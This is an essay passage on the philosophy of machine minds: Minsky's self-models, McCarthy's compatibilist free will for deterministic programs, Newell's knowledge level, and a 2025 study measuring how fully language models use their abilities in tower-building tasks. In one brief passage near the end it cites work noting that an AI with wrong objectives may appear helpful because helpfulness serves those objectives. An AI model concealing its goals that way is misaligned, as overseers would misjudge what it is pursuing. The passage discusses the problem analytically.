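Dennett gave a practical answer in *True Believers*. He noted that adding ten per cent to what a system must handle, such as the number of words it recognises, tends to multiply its internal complexity many times over. Block's machine would have to store more conversations than there are particles in the universe. Any real system that copes with such variety must use a method that needs far less storage, so Dennett thought his test severely limited what could be inside a believer. Block could accept this and still insist that the method makes the system intelligent, and that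 the behaviour is only evidence of that method. He seems right, since otherwise it wouldn't matter that his machine just looks up its replies.

A thermostat has almost nothing to assess by Block's standard, because it works like a three-row table. A complex program might meet the standard or fail it. SAM's answers came partly from inference and partly from its script, and only someone who inspected the program could tell which. Language models can't be storing every conversation, for the reason Dennett gave, but they may have memorised the answer to a particular question.

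## Can a deterministic program have free will and a model of itself?

McCarthy listed free will and consciousness, along with beliefs, among the qualities that people could legitimately ascribe to machines. Free will looks the hardest to defend. A program is deterministic if its state and inputs settle what it does next. A deterministic chess program restarted from the same state will always make the same move, so it is hard to see how it could have made another. Minsky explained why people, and eventually machines, would believe that they had free will, while McCarthy tried to say when a machine really has it.

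### Why a machine might insist that it has a mind

Minsky began *Matter, Mind and Models* (1965) by defining a model. He called one thing a model of another, for a given observer, if the observer could use the first to answer his questions about the second. The model is good if most of the answers that matter to him are right. For example, a flat street map is a good model of a town for a driver, but a bad one for a cyclist who wants to avoid hills. Minsky thought that definitions that left out the observer ended up circular or relied on vague talk of "essential features".

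Someone who can predict what would happen if he dropped a glass must have something inside him that serves as a model of the world. Minsky called the person M and this model W*. M is part of the world, so W* includes a model of M, called M*. M uses M* to answer ordinary questions about himself, such as how tall he is. To say what kind of thing he is, he has to describe M* in general terms, which requires a model of M*, called M**.

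People usually explain a rolling ball by forces and a walking man by his purposes. Minsky concluded that a person's model of the world has roughly two parts, one for physical matters and one for goals, meanings and social life. M* is divided the same way. When someone asks M what he is, he consults M**, finds two parts, and says that he has a mind as well as a body. His answer fairly describes how his self-model is organised, but it doesn't show that he is made of two kinds of stuff. If he tries to say more, he gets confused, because the two parts overlap and their connections are hard to describe.

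Minsky didn't expect science to change this much. Chemists kept their own concepts after quantum theory arrived because its basic notions are too remote from practical problems. Similarly, a complete theory of the brain wouldn't help much to explain why a friend is late for dinner.

Minsky's explanation of free will is more speculative. M recognises rules in some areas of his mind and none in others. He could attribute the gaps to chance, but then chance would control him where rules do not. Minsky conjectured that children learn to recognise and resent compulsion, and that adults feel the same resentment when told that laws control their behaviour. So M adds a third part to his self-model, the will. He can't say anything definite about it, because whenever he notices a regularity there, he moves that regularity to the part that follows rules.

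Minsky wrote that nobody should be surprised if intelligent machines turned out as confused and stubborn about these questions as people are. In his view, how strongly a machine believes it has free will is evidence only about its model of itself. The argument about minds and bodies would apply to any machine that predicts objects one way and people another, but the argument about the will depends on a human childhood, and a machine without one might leave the gap unfilled. Explaining why people believe something also does not show that the belief is false.

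Minsky also answered the worry that no machine could contain a complete model of itself. A computer can print a full description of itself and use that description to work out what it would do in an imagined case. But it can't analyse every step as it takes it, because it would never get past the first one.

### What an automaton can do but won't

McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program to decide what to do by comparing the results of the actions it can take. They needed a definition of "can" under which a deterministic program has several options, even though it will take only one of them.

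McCarthy and Hayes pictured the world as a system of *automata*, simple machines that each have a state and send signals to one another. At each tick of a clock, an automaton's state and the signals it receives determine its next state. To work out what an automaton p can do, they imagined replacing the signals it sends with any others. If some sequence of signals would eventually bring about a condition π, starting from situation s, then p can bring it about, whatever rules p actually uses to pick its signals. They wrote this as can(p, π, s).

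Their example has three automata, all of which start in state 0. At each tick, automaton 2 adds to its state the signal from automaton 1 and twice the signal from automaton 3. Automaton 1 sends 2 at the first tick and 1 at every later tick. Automaton 3 always sends 0. The question is whether automaton 2 is ever in state 1.

| Signals | Automaton 2 after one tick | Is it ever in state 1? |
|---|---|---|
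| The signals that the automata really send | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | No. It goes on to 3, 4 and so on, and never comes down. |
| A 1 in place of automaton 1's first signal | 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 | Yes |
| Any whole number x, from 0 up, in place of automaton 3's first signal | 0 + 2 + 2x, which is at least 2 | No, whatever x is |

So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1 but won't, whereas automaton 3 can't. This is a definite difference, even though the whole system is deterministic.

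If signals also arrive from outside the system, "can" has two senses. In the first, a single fixed sequence of outputs must work whatever signals arrive. In the second, the outputs may depend on the signals. A driver on a windy road can stay in lane only in the second sense, because no fixed series of steering movements would work in every wind.

What a person can do depends on where the cut comes. If it comes at the joints, a man can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If it comes where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't, because his muscles are too weak. But he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned, because the right nerve signals would keep him upright. McCarthy and Hayes also imagined an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the rest of the brain, where the man's knowledge is. If the cut comes between the two, he can't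 dial the President's secret telephone number because he doesn't know it, although he could dial those digits if someone read them out. McCarthy and Hayes thought that all these senses of "can" were useful and that nobody should look for a single best one.

The answer also depends on how the observer divides up the world. One Martian watching a meeting might see several people, while another might treat all the heads as one automaton and all the bodies as another. McCarthy and Hayes preferred the first division because a head interacts more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and continues to do so after the meeting. They also gave a rough counting argument: few automata can be split into two parts that exchange only a few different signals, so one that can be split this way is very unlikely to allow a second, quite different split. This is a good reason to prefer people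 to a collection of heads, but it doesn't help us choose between dividing a person at the joints and at the nerves, because both are natural places to divide.

As McCarthy pointed out ten years later, they had missed that a sentence with "can" in it may not translate into any single statement about the world, and may have a definite meaning only within an approximate theory.

### Free actions

McCarthy's 1979 paper also gives a test for whether a particular action was free. The test applies within a theory that ascribes beliefs to a machine and assumes that the machine does what it believes will advance its goals. In such a theory, the belief "I should do X now" causes the machine to do X. The action was free if changing this belief to "I shouldn't do X now" would have prevented it.

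Suppose a booking program refuses a traveller a seat because it believes it should keep the last one for the crew. If changing that belief would get the traveller his seat, the refusal is free. If the line to the airline is down, he won't get a seat whatever the program believes, so its failure to book one isn't free. McCarthy thought people could settle whether an action was free according to a given theory while still arguing about the theory, as they can with counterfactuals.

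On its own, the test is too easy to pass. Anyone willing to ascribe "I should turn on the heat now" to a thermostat could say that it heats the room of its own free will. McCarthy later added the requirement that the system consider alternatives, which excludes the thermostat.

### "I can, but I won't"

A chess program deciding whether to take a bishop has to work out what would happen if it took the bishop and what would happen if it didn't, though it will do only one of these. If it could represent only the move it was going to make, it would have nothing to compare and no way to determine which move that was. Until it finishes comparing, it hasn't computed what it will do, so it is right to treat every legal move as one it can make.

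In *A Computational Theory of Consciousness*, McDermott makes a similar argument about a robot standing next to a bomb with a lit fuse. The robot can predict the explosion from what it knows about fuses. But it would be useless for the robot to predict, in the same way, that it will still be standing there, so it has to treat its own next move as open.

McCarthy (2000) took the phrase "I can, but I won't" from Sarah McCarthy, aged four, and wrote it in logic:

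Can(Result(a,s), s) ∧ Result(a′,s) <good Result(a,s) → ¬WillDo(a′,s)

Here Result(a,s) is the situation that follows from doing a in situation s, and <good means "is not as good as". If an agent can reach a situation by doing a, and doing a′ would lead to a worse one, then it won't do a′. The formula doesn't imply that a′ is impossible.

*Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy 2002, revised until 2005) divides a choice into two stages. In the first, the agent works out its possible actions and their consequences, using a theory that leaves open which action it will take. In the second, it picks the action whose consequences it prefers. McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who can do A1 and have two million dollars or do A2 and have one million. John prefers more money, so he does A1. The process John uses to choose is deterministic, even though the theory it uses in the first stage isn't.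 McCarthy thought that people feel they have free will because they can observe the first stage in themselves.

By this standard, free will depends on how a system chooses. A noughts-and-crosses program that compares moves has it, while a program that makes exactly the same moves by looking up each position in a table doesn't. Ned Block had used a similar contrast to argue that intelligence isn't just a matter of behaviour. The standard also gives odd results. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* observes that animals seem able to choose what to do, though people usually think that only persons have free will. McCarthy thought that chess programs have free will and frogs almost certainly don't, because a frog that sees a fly just flicks out its tongue.

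McCarthy proposed an experiment to test whether an ape can follow a path in its head. The ape pushes a lever to send a prize left or right. The prize then bounces off six baffles, each set one of two ways, and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible combinations of settings. If an ape that had practised on 32 of them could get the prize on the other 32 without more trial and error, McCarthy thought it reasonable to conclude that the ape was following the prize's path in its head. That would be good evidence, though the ape might have found a simpler rule that gave the same answers.

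### Knowing about one's own choices

Having choices is different from knowing about them. An ordinary chess program scores its legal moves one at a time. Human players also think about the whole set of moves. They call a position "cramped" if it offers few moves that aren't disastrous, and they try to cramp their opponents. McCarthy thought a robot should likewise be able to notice that it had too few options and arrange to have more next time.

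For this the robot needs beliefs about itself. McCarthy had distinguished four levels of self-consciousness in 1979, treating awareness as belief in certain sentences.

| Level | What the machine has | A delivery robot's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Facts about itself that it can nearly always observe or control | It registers the angle of its arm. |
| 2 | A term "I" for a lasting object like other objects | "I am in the corridor." |
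| 3 | "I" as one actor among others | "I can open the door if I have the key, and so can the porter." |
| 4 | Beliefs, wants and abilities ascribed to "I", with beliefs about the past and the power to imagine the future | "Yesterday I believed the door was locked." |

He didn't make a body a condition, because he wanted to allow for a computer whose sensors and motors were scattered over many places.

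McCarthy (1995), in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, concentrated on the fourth level, where consciousness of self means having certain facts about one's own mental processes. A robot will often need to conclude that it can't answer a question from memory and has to look elsewhere. A failed search doesn't prove that the answer isn't there, so McCarthy borrowed a method from mathematical logic. The robot shows that if its present beliefs are consistent, they stay consistent whether it adds the answer "yes" or the answer "no". Its beliefs therefore don't settle the question. McCarthy admitted that programs with much of this self-knowledge didn't yet exist.

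In *Todd Moody's Zombies* (1997), McCarthy described consciousness as a collection of interacting processes that would be useful to an animal or machine. These include keeping a journal of events, observing one's own goals, knowing where one's beliefs came from and knowing what one can achieve. His 2004 slides, *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?*, list a computer's battery level alongside its hopes, its fears and the actions it is free to choose among. None of this requires the machine to feel anything. McCarthy thought that if experience does have the felt qualities some philosophers describe, robots could apparently do everything people do without them.

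### Is this really free will?

McCarthy's view is a form of *compatibilism*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) defines as the thesis that free will is compatible with determinism. He named Locke and Hume as predecessors. In *Free will and determinism* (1984), a letter to the AI researcher Don Perlis, he wrote that the philosopher R. E. Hobart was "more or less on our side". Hobart had argued in 1934 that free will needs determinism, since an action that didn't come from a person's own character would hardly be hers. McCarthy thought that philosophers had missed a question AI researchers couldn't avoid, namely what attitude to its own free will a designer should build into a robot.

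The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* presents the opposing view. Peter van Inwagen argues that if determinism is true, everything a person does follows from the laws of nature and the distant past. Nobody has any choice about those, so nobody has any choice about what follows from them. Someone who accepts this will say that automaton 1 can't really send a 1, because its rules and starting state make it send a 2. McCarthy and Hayes get a different answer only by supposing that its wire is cut, which never actually happens.

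A compatibilist could reply that this is how we normally use "can". For example, a car that never leaves town can still go a hundred miles an hour. If we say that neither automaton 1 nor automaton 3 can put automaton 2 in state 1, we lose a distinction that every planner needs. This defends the definition well, but van Inwagen could accept the distinction and deny that it amounts to freedom.

Another objection is that McCarthy's account covers the ability to act but not control over what one wants. A man terrified of dogs would stroke the dog if he decided to, so he can do it when the cut is made at the organ of will, but his terror stops him from ever deciding to. Greedy John has a similar limitation, since nothing in the theory lets him ask whether money is worth wanting. In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an addict who takes a drug because he wants it but wishes he didn't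 want it. Frankfurt held that a person's will is free only if he can have the will he wants.

One reply is to extend the theory. At McCarthy's fourth level, a machine can have beliefs about its own wants, and it could also prefer some wants to others. McCarthy observed that people sometimes deliberately cut off their own options because they fear their preferences will change. He found the conditions for this too difficult to formalise.

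Even such a machine wouldn't have chosen all its wants, but neither has any person. To choose what to want, a person has to rely on something she already cares about, so she can't have chosen everything she cares about. Randomness in the brain wouldn't help, because a random want isn't a chosen one. If free will requires complete control over one's wants, nobody has it. Dennett's *Elbow Room* (1984) defends more modest kinds of free will as the ones worth wanting. McCarthy's political example was East Germany, which denied its citizens choices but not whatever freedom quantum mechanics might provide.

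These replies answer the demand for complete control, but they don't show that greedy John has as much free will as a person, since people sometimes think about what they want and change it. McCarthy could agree, because he held that free will comes in kinds and degrees, and that a car has none, a chess program has a little and a human has a lot.

### Praise, blame and rights

McCarthy separated the question of free will from the question of blame, though people often care about the first because of the second. In 1979 he listed what a theory of machine morality would need. It would give criteria for judging ascriptions of morality to actions, as his definition of belief did for ascriptions of belief. It would need at least one moral axiom that wasn't a statement of physical fact. It would also have to give meaning to claims like "It believed the action would harm someone", and it might have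 to treat the machine as a member of some kind of society.

No machine of the time had the beliefs this requires, and McCarthy thought a machine could be extremely good at solving problems without them. He also doubted that people should build machines that could be judged morally or legitimately claim rights, even if they learned how.

Free will and blame are less separate than McCarthy suggested. He noted that an older legal test for insanity depends on whether the accused could understand the nature and consequences of his acts, which is close to McCarthy's own test for free will. So the ability to foresee consequences matters to blame, though it isn't enough for it. A chess program foresees that it will take a bishop, but it doesn't know that losing might upset someone. McCarthy was also unsure whether all praise of robots was artificial, since praising a robot might lead it to repeat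 what it did.

### AI agents that make plans

In 2025 the philosopher Christian List argued that whether an AI system has free will depends on whether the best explanation of what it does treats it as an agent with intentions, alternatives to choose between, and control over its actions. He argued against looking instead for a mysterious property, randomness in the program, or unpredictable behaviour.

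In earlier work, List pointed out that many physical states can fit the same description of an agent's beliefs and goals. These states may lead to different actions, so the description leaves more than one action open even if physics doesn't. McCarthy had noticed the same thing about chess. A human player may be able to tell that a program will make one of two moves, but not which one. McCarthy called the player's picture an approximation to a deterministic system, whereas List thinks the alternative actions are real if the best explanations need them.

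Also in 2025, Frank Martela applied List's conditions to agents that combine a language model with memory and planning. His two examples were Voyager, which sets itself goals in the video game Minecraft and changes its plans when they fail, and an imaginary assassin drone. He argued that nobody can explain what either does without assuming that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions, and concluded that both have "functional" free will. He didn't claim that they are conscious, or that their intentions interrupt physical causes.

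Voyager's behaviour makes this plausible, but McCarthy would also have wanted to know how it chooses. An agent may write out three options, compare them and then do what it would have done anyway. Following his 1979 test, a researcher can check for this by changing the agent's written conclusion from "I should dig here" to "I shouldn't dig here", leaving everything else alone and seeing whether it still digs. If it does, the written deliberation wasn't controlling the action, though some other process inside the model might have been.

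Asking the agent whether it has free will would be much less informative. Minsky expected a machine's answer to reveal its model of itself, but a language model is trained on a great deal of what people say about their own free will, and its answer may only repeat that.

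## What is the knowledge level, and is it real?

McCarthy's criteria for belief and his test for free actions both assume that a machine does what it believes will achieve its goals. Newell turned this assumption into a law. In August 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he proposed that computers have a level of organisation above their programs. At that level, the law connects what a system knows with what it does.

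### A field that couldn't agree

AI researchers used "representation" almost as a technical term, for data structures together with the operations that read and write them. They used "knowledge" loosely, for whatever a representation has. Newell thought the field was confused about both and gave three signs of this confusion.

Researchers talked about representation as if it were magic. For example, the puzzle about dominoes on a board with two missing corners is easy once you think to count the colours. Nobody could say how a program might come up with that idea, so people supposed it took some special kind of intelligence.

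AI researchers had also quarrelled about logic. In 1965 Alan Robinson devised resolution, a way of proving theorems that suited computers, and for a while researchers thought they had a general reasoning engine. Within about five years they found resolution was too weak to prove hard theorems or plan a robot's actions. Many concluded that logic itself was bad for AI.

The clearest sign was a survey by Ronald Brachman and Brian Smith, whose questionnaire took well over an hour to read. They received about 80 replies, many long and careful, and found no agreement on any substantive question. One respondent called standard practice in representing knowledge "the scandal of AI". Newell didn't think things were that bad, but he wanted the field to work out what knowledge is.

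### What makes something a level

Newell held that each level at which engineers describe a computer has a medium that the system processes, components that do the processing, laws for putting components together, and laws of behaviour. At the register level, for example, the medium is bits, which the computer holds in small stores called registers. He then described the knowledge level in the same terms.

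| | Register level | Symbol level | Knowledge level |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Digital circuit | Computer running a program | Agent |
| Medium | Groups of bits | Symbols and expressions | Knowledge |
| Components | Registers and units that combine bits | Memories and operations | Goals, actions and a body |
| How components combine | Paths that carry bits between them | Symbols that lead to other structures | No laws, because every agent has the same components |
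| Law of behaviour | Logical operations | Carrying out instructions in order | Principle of rationality |

People can work at one level and ignore the others, but engineers can also define everything at one level in terms of the level below. The two definitions have to agree, though they never agree perfectly, because a faulty transistor can make a program print a result that nothing in the program explains.

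### The principle of rationality

An agent has a body it can act with, some knowledge, and some goals. A goal is knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent tries to bring about. According to the principle of rationality, if an agent knows that an action will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

"Selects" here means only that the action goes on a list of candidates. Newell added further principles to shorten the list. Suppose a woman wants to get home, and the left and right roads both lead there. Both stay on the list. If she also wants bread, and only the left road passes a bakery, she takes the action that serves both goals:

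{left, right} ∩ {left} = {left}

Newell then defined knowledge as whatever an observer can ascribe to an agent that makes its behaviour follow from this principle. He admitted that this might seem "reverse, even perverse". If a man who wants to enter a shop walks past the front door to the side entrance, an observer can explain this by ascribing to him the knowledge that the front door is locked. Knowledge in this sense can be false. If the front door is actually unlocked, a philosopher would say that the man only believed it was locked. Newell thought AI had no use for this distinction, because all the knowledge it dealt with could be wrong.

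### Four surprises

Newell pointed out four ways in which the knowledge level differs from the levels below it.

The knowledge level has no internal structure. An agent's components have only one arrangement, unlike the parts of a circuit, which engineers can connect in different ways to make different circuits. Two agents with the same body can differ only in what they know and what they want, so an observer can predict what an agent will do without knowing how it works inside.

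The knowledge level's law, the principle of rationality, applies to the whole agent at once and specifies no mechanism. A circuit's behaviour, by contrast, results from each part responding to its own inputs. Newell compared the principle of rationality with Fermat's principle that light takes the quickest path between two points. Physicists can use Fermat's principle to predict where a ray will go, although the ray also obeys laws that apply at each point along the way.

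A complete description at the knowledge level may not determine what the agent will do. Newell's example was Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?* A king catches his daughter's lover and makes him choose between two identical doors. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful woman he must marry. The princess finds out which is which, and that the woman is her chief rival in beauty. She nods towards one door, and he opens it. Stockton ends by asking what was behind it.

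The princess wants her lover to live and doesn't want him to marry her rival, and each door defeats one of these goals. A theorist could say that she must have preferred one outcome, but she may not have had a preference before she was forced to choose. Newell wrote that the dilemma belonged to the princess and not to the scientist. He called the knowledge level "radically incomplete" because whole ranges of behaviour can be explained only by symbol-level processes.

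Finally, knowledge isn't a physical thing with a location, because it requires both data structures and the processes that use them. A bit, by contrast, is a voltage at a certain place, and an expression occupies certain memory cells.

### A rook on the back row

Newell drew a diagram of an observer watching an agent. The agent has a symbol system, S, which computes its actions. The observer uses his own symbol system, S′, to work out what he would do with the agent's goals and in its situation, and predicts that the agent will do the same. He ascribes knowledge to the agent, but the only physical things involved are S, S′ and the world around them.

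Suppose a chess program has White, with a king on g1 and a rook on e1. Black has a king on g8 behind pawns on f7, g7 and h7. Moving the rook to e8 is checkmate, because the rook attacks the king along the back row and the pawns block the king's escape. An observer who ascribes to the program knowledge of the rules and the position, and the goal of winning as quickly as possible, will predict this move without knowing anything about its code.

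One program might store a list of the six pieces and their squares, then try White's 17 legal moves and check Black's replies to each. Another might also store the pattern of a king trapped behind its own pawns, and find the move almost at once. Both programs have the knowledge that rook to e8 is mate, but the first has to do more work to use it. Newell summarized this in the slogan "Representation = Knowledge + Access".

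From the list of six pieces, a player can also work out the answers to many other questions, such as whether the rook can take a pawn next move, or whether it could do so if the black king had moved. Newell argued that an observer can't limit in advance the questions that might matter to a capable player. A full table of what the player knows would therefore be endless, and the player has to work out the relevant parts when they are needed.

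### Does an agent know everything that follows?

Newell held that if a set of logical sentences describes an agent's knowledge, the agent knows everything that follows from them, which logicians call their *closure*. This sounds absurd, because the rules of chess determine how a game ends when both sides play perfectly, so a child who has just learned the rules would already know the outcome. McCarthy's criteria required only that a machine believe the obvious consequences of its other beliefs.

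Newell knew that philosophers had rejected such accounts because of counterexamples like this. He replied that the knowledge level is an approximation. It is a good guide to whether someone can find the bedroom in their own house or add up a column of figures, but a poor guide to whether they will remember a telephone number they have just looked up, or what they will conclude from unfamiliar axioms in a few minutes.

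He also saw that people can use the word "approximation" to dodge any difficulty. He thought he could avoid this because AI had a second theory, at the symbol level, about how systems search and remember. According to that theory, the child doesn't know how a perfect game ends because the search would take far too long.

This is a good defence when someone can check the processing separately. Newell's example was the claim that a chess program can't avoid a draw because it doesn't know about repeated positions. He took this to mean that the program would never choose the right move, however long its present procedures worked on its present data. A programmer can test that by reading the code. If the program finds the move when given an extra hour, it had the knowledge and lacked only time. Such checks are much harder with people, and it is too easy to blame a failed prediction on poor memory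 or too little thought.

Contradictions cause a different problem, because in standard logic everything follows from a contradiction. An agent with two conflicting beliefs would therefore know every sentence and its negation. Newell took this as a sign that a logical description of an agent may work only within limits.

### Is any behaviour rational for some goal?

If we may ascribe any beliefs and goals that make behaviour rational, we can apparently make sense of any behaviour. In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich imagined an agent called Garfield who opens a refrigerator and eats a plate of lasagna, a meat loaf and a carton of milk. Garfield may be hungry, he may want to be as heavy as possible, or he may believe that the refrigerator will explode unless he opens it and eats everything inside. His behaviour is equally rational in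 all three cases.

Newell dealt with an extreme version of this problem in a footnote. A theorist can always give an agent a complete set of preferences that dictates its choice in every possible situation. Newell said that this "abandons the enterprise", because the preferences amount to a list of what the agent does, and its knowledge of the world plays no part in explaining its choices. He expected an agent's goals to be fairly stable, so that an observer could learn them from some of its behaviour and use them to predict the rest.

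Stable goals can be tested. If someone puts a plate of lasagna on the other side of the room, a hungry Garfield will walk over and eat it, while a Garfield who fears an explosion has no reason to. Continuing to feed him will make it clearer whether he wanted to satisfy his hunger or to gain weight. An observer can keep the explosion theory by adding that plates explode too, but McCarthy's economy criterion would count against it. Dietterich thought that observers also reject such theories because the theories conflict with what they know about refrigerators.

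Some rival goals are harder to separate. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask whether a mouse in a maze wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also criticise a recent definition under which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the system pursues that goal. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good for getting cheese, so the definition can't distinguish a mouse that wanders at random from one that is looking for cheese. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a measurement shows only how well a model fits a system.

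Their examples show that goals can be vaguer than the words for them, and that the definition needs care when the agent can't affect the outcome. But the conclusion goes too far, because how well a model fits a system depends partly on the system. For example, a mouse that runs to the cheese wherever the experimenter puts it differs from a stone, whatever model the experimenter prefers.

A more serious difficulty is that two agents with different goals may act alike for a long time. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an AI system with the wrong objectives may still be helpful because helpfulness serves those objectives. Someone relying on the principle of rationality would ascribe the wrong goal to it until circumstances changed. Looking inside the system might reveal the difference earlier.

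### In the world or in the eye of the beholder?

Newell's argument that levels are real depends on the fact that not everything has them. A person can ignore the appearance of any object and consider only its mass. But an engineer can't describe just any electronic circuit as processing bits, because in most possible circuits the voltages don't behave that way. So when the description fits, the engineer learns something about the circuit. Newell claimed the same for the knowledge level.

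His claim depends on the answer to the objection about Garfield. If everything were rational for some set of goals, a knowledge-level description would fit everything, so we would learn nothing from it. If the goals must be stable and lead to correct predictions in new situations, most things have no such description, and having one is a real property.

The comparison with circuits is weaker in another way. Engineers can usually build a circuit or a program from its description by routine methods, and Newell thought this was part of what makes those levels real. Nobody had a routine method for building an agent from the description "knows about cars and wants to mend this one". Newell speculated that AI might develop one, but admitted that this was mostly hope. The lower levels also determine behaviour completely, apart from faults. The evidence supports the claim that some systems have real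 patterns of rational behaviour, but it doesn't show that these patterns form a level as complete as the ones below.

That is close to Dennett's position. Newell wrote that he and Dennett were trying to describe exactly the same class of systems, and that rationality had the same role in both theories. He matched the intentional stance with the knowledge level. He also thought that Dennett had provided no technical analysis, had not explained in detail how one level reduces to another, and had left the levels in the eye of the beholder. This last complaint was fair in 1980. It was less fair a year later, when Dennett argued that the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them. (Neither the patterns nor the principle of rationality explains how knowledge comes to be about the world, which Newell left to the lower levels.)

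Newell said that McCarthy's paper on ascribing mental qualities made many of the same points without proposing a new level. They disagreed about logic. Newell thought that scientists should use logic to analyse what an agent knows, but that the agent itself might reason in some other way. He once put this view to McCarthy in public, and McCarthy flatly denied it.

McCarthy and Newell approached one of McCarthy's puzzles differently. A program learns that Mary has the same telephone number as Mike, that Pat knows Mike's number, and that Pat dialled it. The program should conclude that Pat dialled Mary's number, but not that Pat knows Mary's number. Ordinary logic lets it replace "Mike's number" with "Mary's number" everywhere, so it wrongly concludes that Pat knows Mary's number. McCarthy looked for a better logic. Newell suggested giving the program a simple model of Pat, with a separate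 store for what Pat knows. The store has a number for Mike and none for Mary, so the program doesn't make this mistake.

Newell's solution works for this case, though he acknowledged that the problem becomes harder if the program knows only that Pat has either Mike's number or his address. The solution also fits poorly with his own theory, because to keep track of what Pat knows, the program has to posit data structures inside Pat, which an observer at the knowledge level was not supposed to need.

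### Three kinds of learning

Dietterich used the knowledge level to classify what learning programs do. He asked how a program would behave with unlimited computing time, so that differences in speed wouldn't count. If this behaviour changes after the program receives information, the program has gained knowledge.

| Program | Example | Does it gain knowledge? | Does the principle of rationality predict what it learns? |
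|---|---|---|---|
| A program that judges whether objects are safe to stack | It works out from its rules why one object can rest on another, then stores a short cut: the upper one must weigh less. | No, it only gets faster. | Yes |
| Prolog, a language for storing facts and rules | It has the rule that all men are mortal. Told that Homer is a man, it answers that Homer is mortal. | Yes | Yes |
| ID3, a program that learns to classify things from examples | Told that a small red square is pretty, it calls everything pretty. Told next that a large black square is ugly, it calls red things pretty and black things ugly. | Yes | No |

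After its second example, ID3 could just as well have learned that small things are pretty and large things ugly. Its knowledge did not make colour the rational choice. To predict what it will learn, someone has to know facts about the symbol level, namely that ID3 builds the smallest set of tests that fits the examples, and how it breaks ties.

Dietterich concluded that the principle of rationality doesn't determine which guesses a learner should make from limited evidence. He suggested extending it with probability theory, or finding out which learning methods work in which environments. This is a large gap in Newell's account, because much of what people learn goes beyond their evidence, as does what a neural network learns from its training data.

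Whether a program has gained knowledge can also depend on where an observer draws the boundary of the system. A program called LEX solved calculus problems and learned which steps to try first. With unlimited time, it could have solved the same problems before learning, so the program as a whole gained no knowledge. But the part that recommended steps did gain knowledge, since it started with no recommendations. Once the boundary is fixed, the answer doesn't depend on the observer.

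Meanwhile, Newell, John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom were building Soar, a program meant to be capable of general intelligence. Soar learned only by *chunking*, which means storing the result of solving a problem in a general form and reusing it later. Dietterich pointed out that chunking by itself just makes a program faster. But the Soar group had shown in 1987 that Soar could also use chunking to store information from outside, which does add knowledge. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) reported further results on learning facts this way and examined how Soar's fixed machinery affects what it can do with its knowledge.

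### Nothing to extract

In the 1980s many AI researchers built expert systems, programs that diagnosed diseases or faults using rules based on interviews with human experts. The researchers complained that getting the knowledge out of the experts' heads was a bottleneck. Clancey (1989), in *The Knowledge Level Reinterpreted*, replied that knowledge is something an observer ascribes to a person to explain how that person regularly deals with their surroundings, not a substance that anyone can store or transfer.

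He compared this with tennis elbow, which nobody can explain by looking only at the arm, or only at the racket and the court, because it results from a long history of playing. Likewise, a description of what an expert knows covers the expert and their surroundings together, from one observer's point of view.

Clancey supported his view by quoting Newell, who had written that no physical structure is the knowledge and that no finite structure could capture knowledge of the world. Clancey was right that these remarks count against the picture of knowledge as a store of statements in the head. But Newell also held that every agent contains a symbol system that encodes its knowledge. Clancey rejected this half of Newell's theory, denying that people have such hidden representations and saying that representations exist only when someone speaks, draws or imagines them. He may be right about people,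 but a chess program's list of pieces is in its memory whether or not anyone looks at it.

Newell's own later thoughts appeared as *Reflections on the knowledge level* (1993), a short article published the year after he died.

### Measuring the gap

Newell said that real systems only approximate the knowledge level, but he gave no way to measure how closely. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a score for how fully a model uses its abilities to reach a goal it has been given:

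goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. If the model's towers average 16 cm, its score is 0.5. A model can score 1 with a mediocre tower if it couldn't have built a taller one.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. They ran each task 30 times for each number of blocks. In one task the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but the readings had a random error, typically about 10 per cent of a block's height. To find out what each model could do, the researchers also asked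 it just to estimate the height of one block. They then ran 10,000 simulations of the towers it would have built if it had measured that accurately throughout.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. In a task to build two towers of similar height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, but went ahead anyway and built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level it was capable of.

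By the principle of rationality, Gemini 1.5 Pro should have measured again. It had the goal, it could take more measurements, and its own comment suggests that it knew they would help. Someone could defend the principle by saying that the model also had the goal of finishing quickly. This is plausible, since Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short. But a goal added after the event explains no more than Garfield's example of the exploding refrigerator does. To explain more, it has to let us predict something new, for example that the same model will also skip steps when it writes code or checks a calculation.

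The researchers found some evidence of a stable trait. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in mostly the same order in how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. That order could reflect how strong a goal each model had of finishing quickly, or how badly it applied its knowledge. Newer models may well measure more carefully, but either explanation could still account for any remaining gap.

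## How do Marr's, Newell's and Pylyshyn's levels differ?

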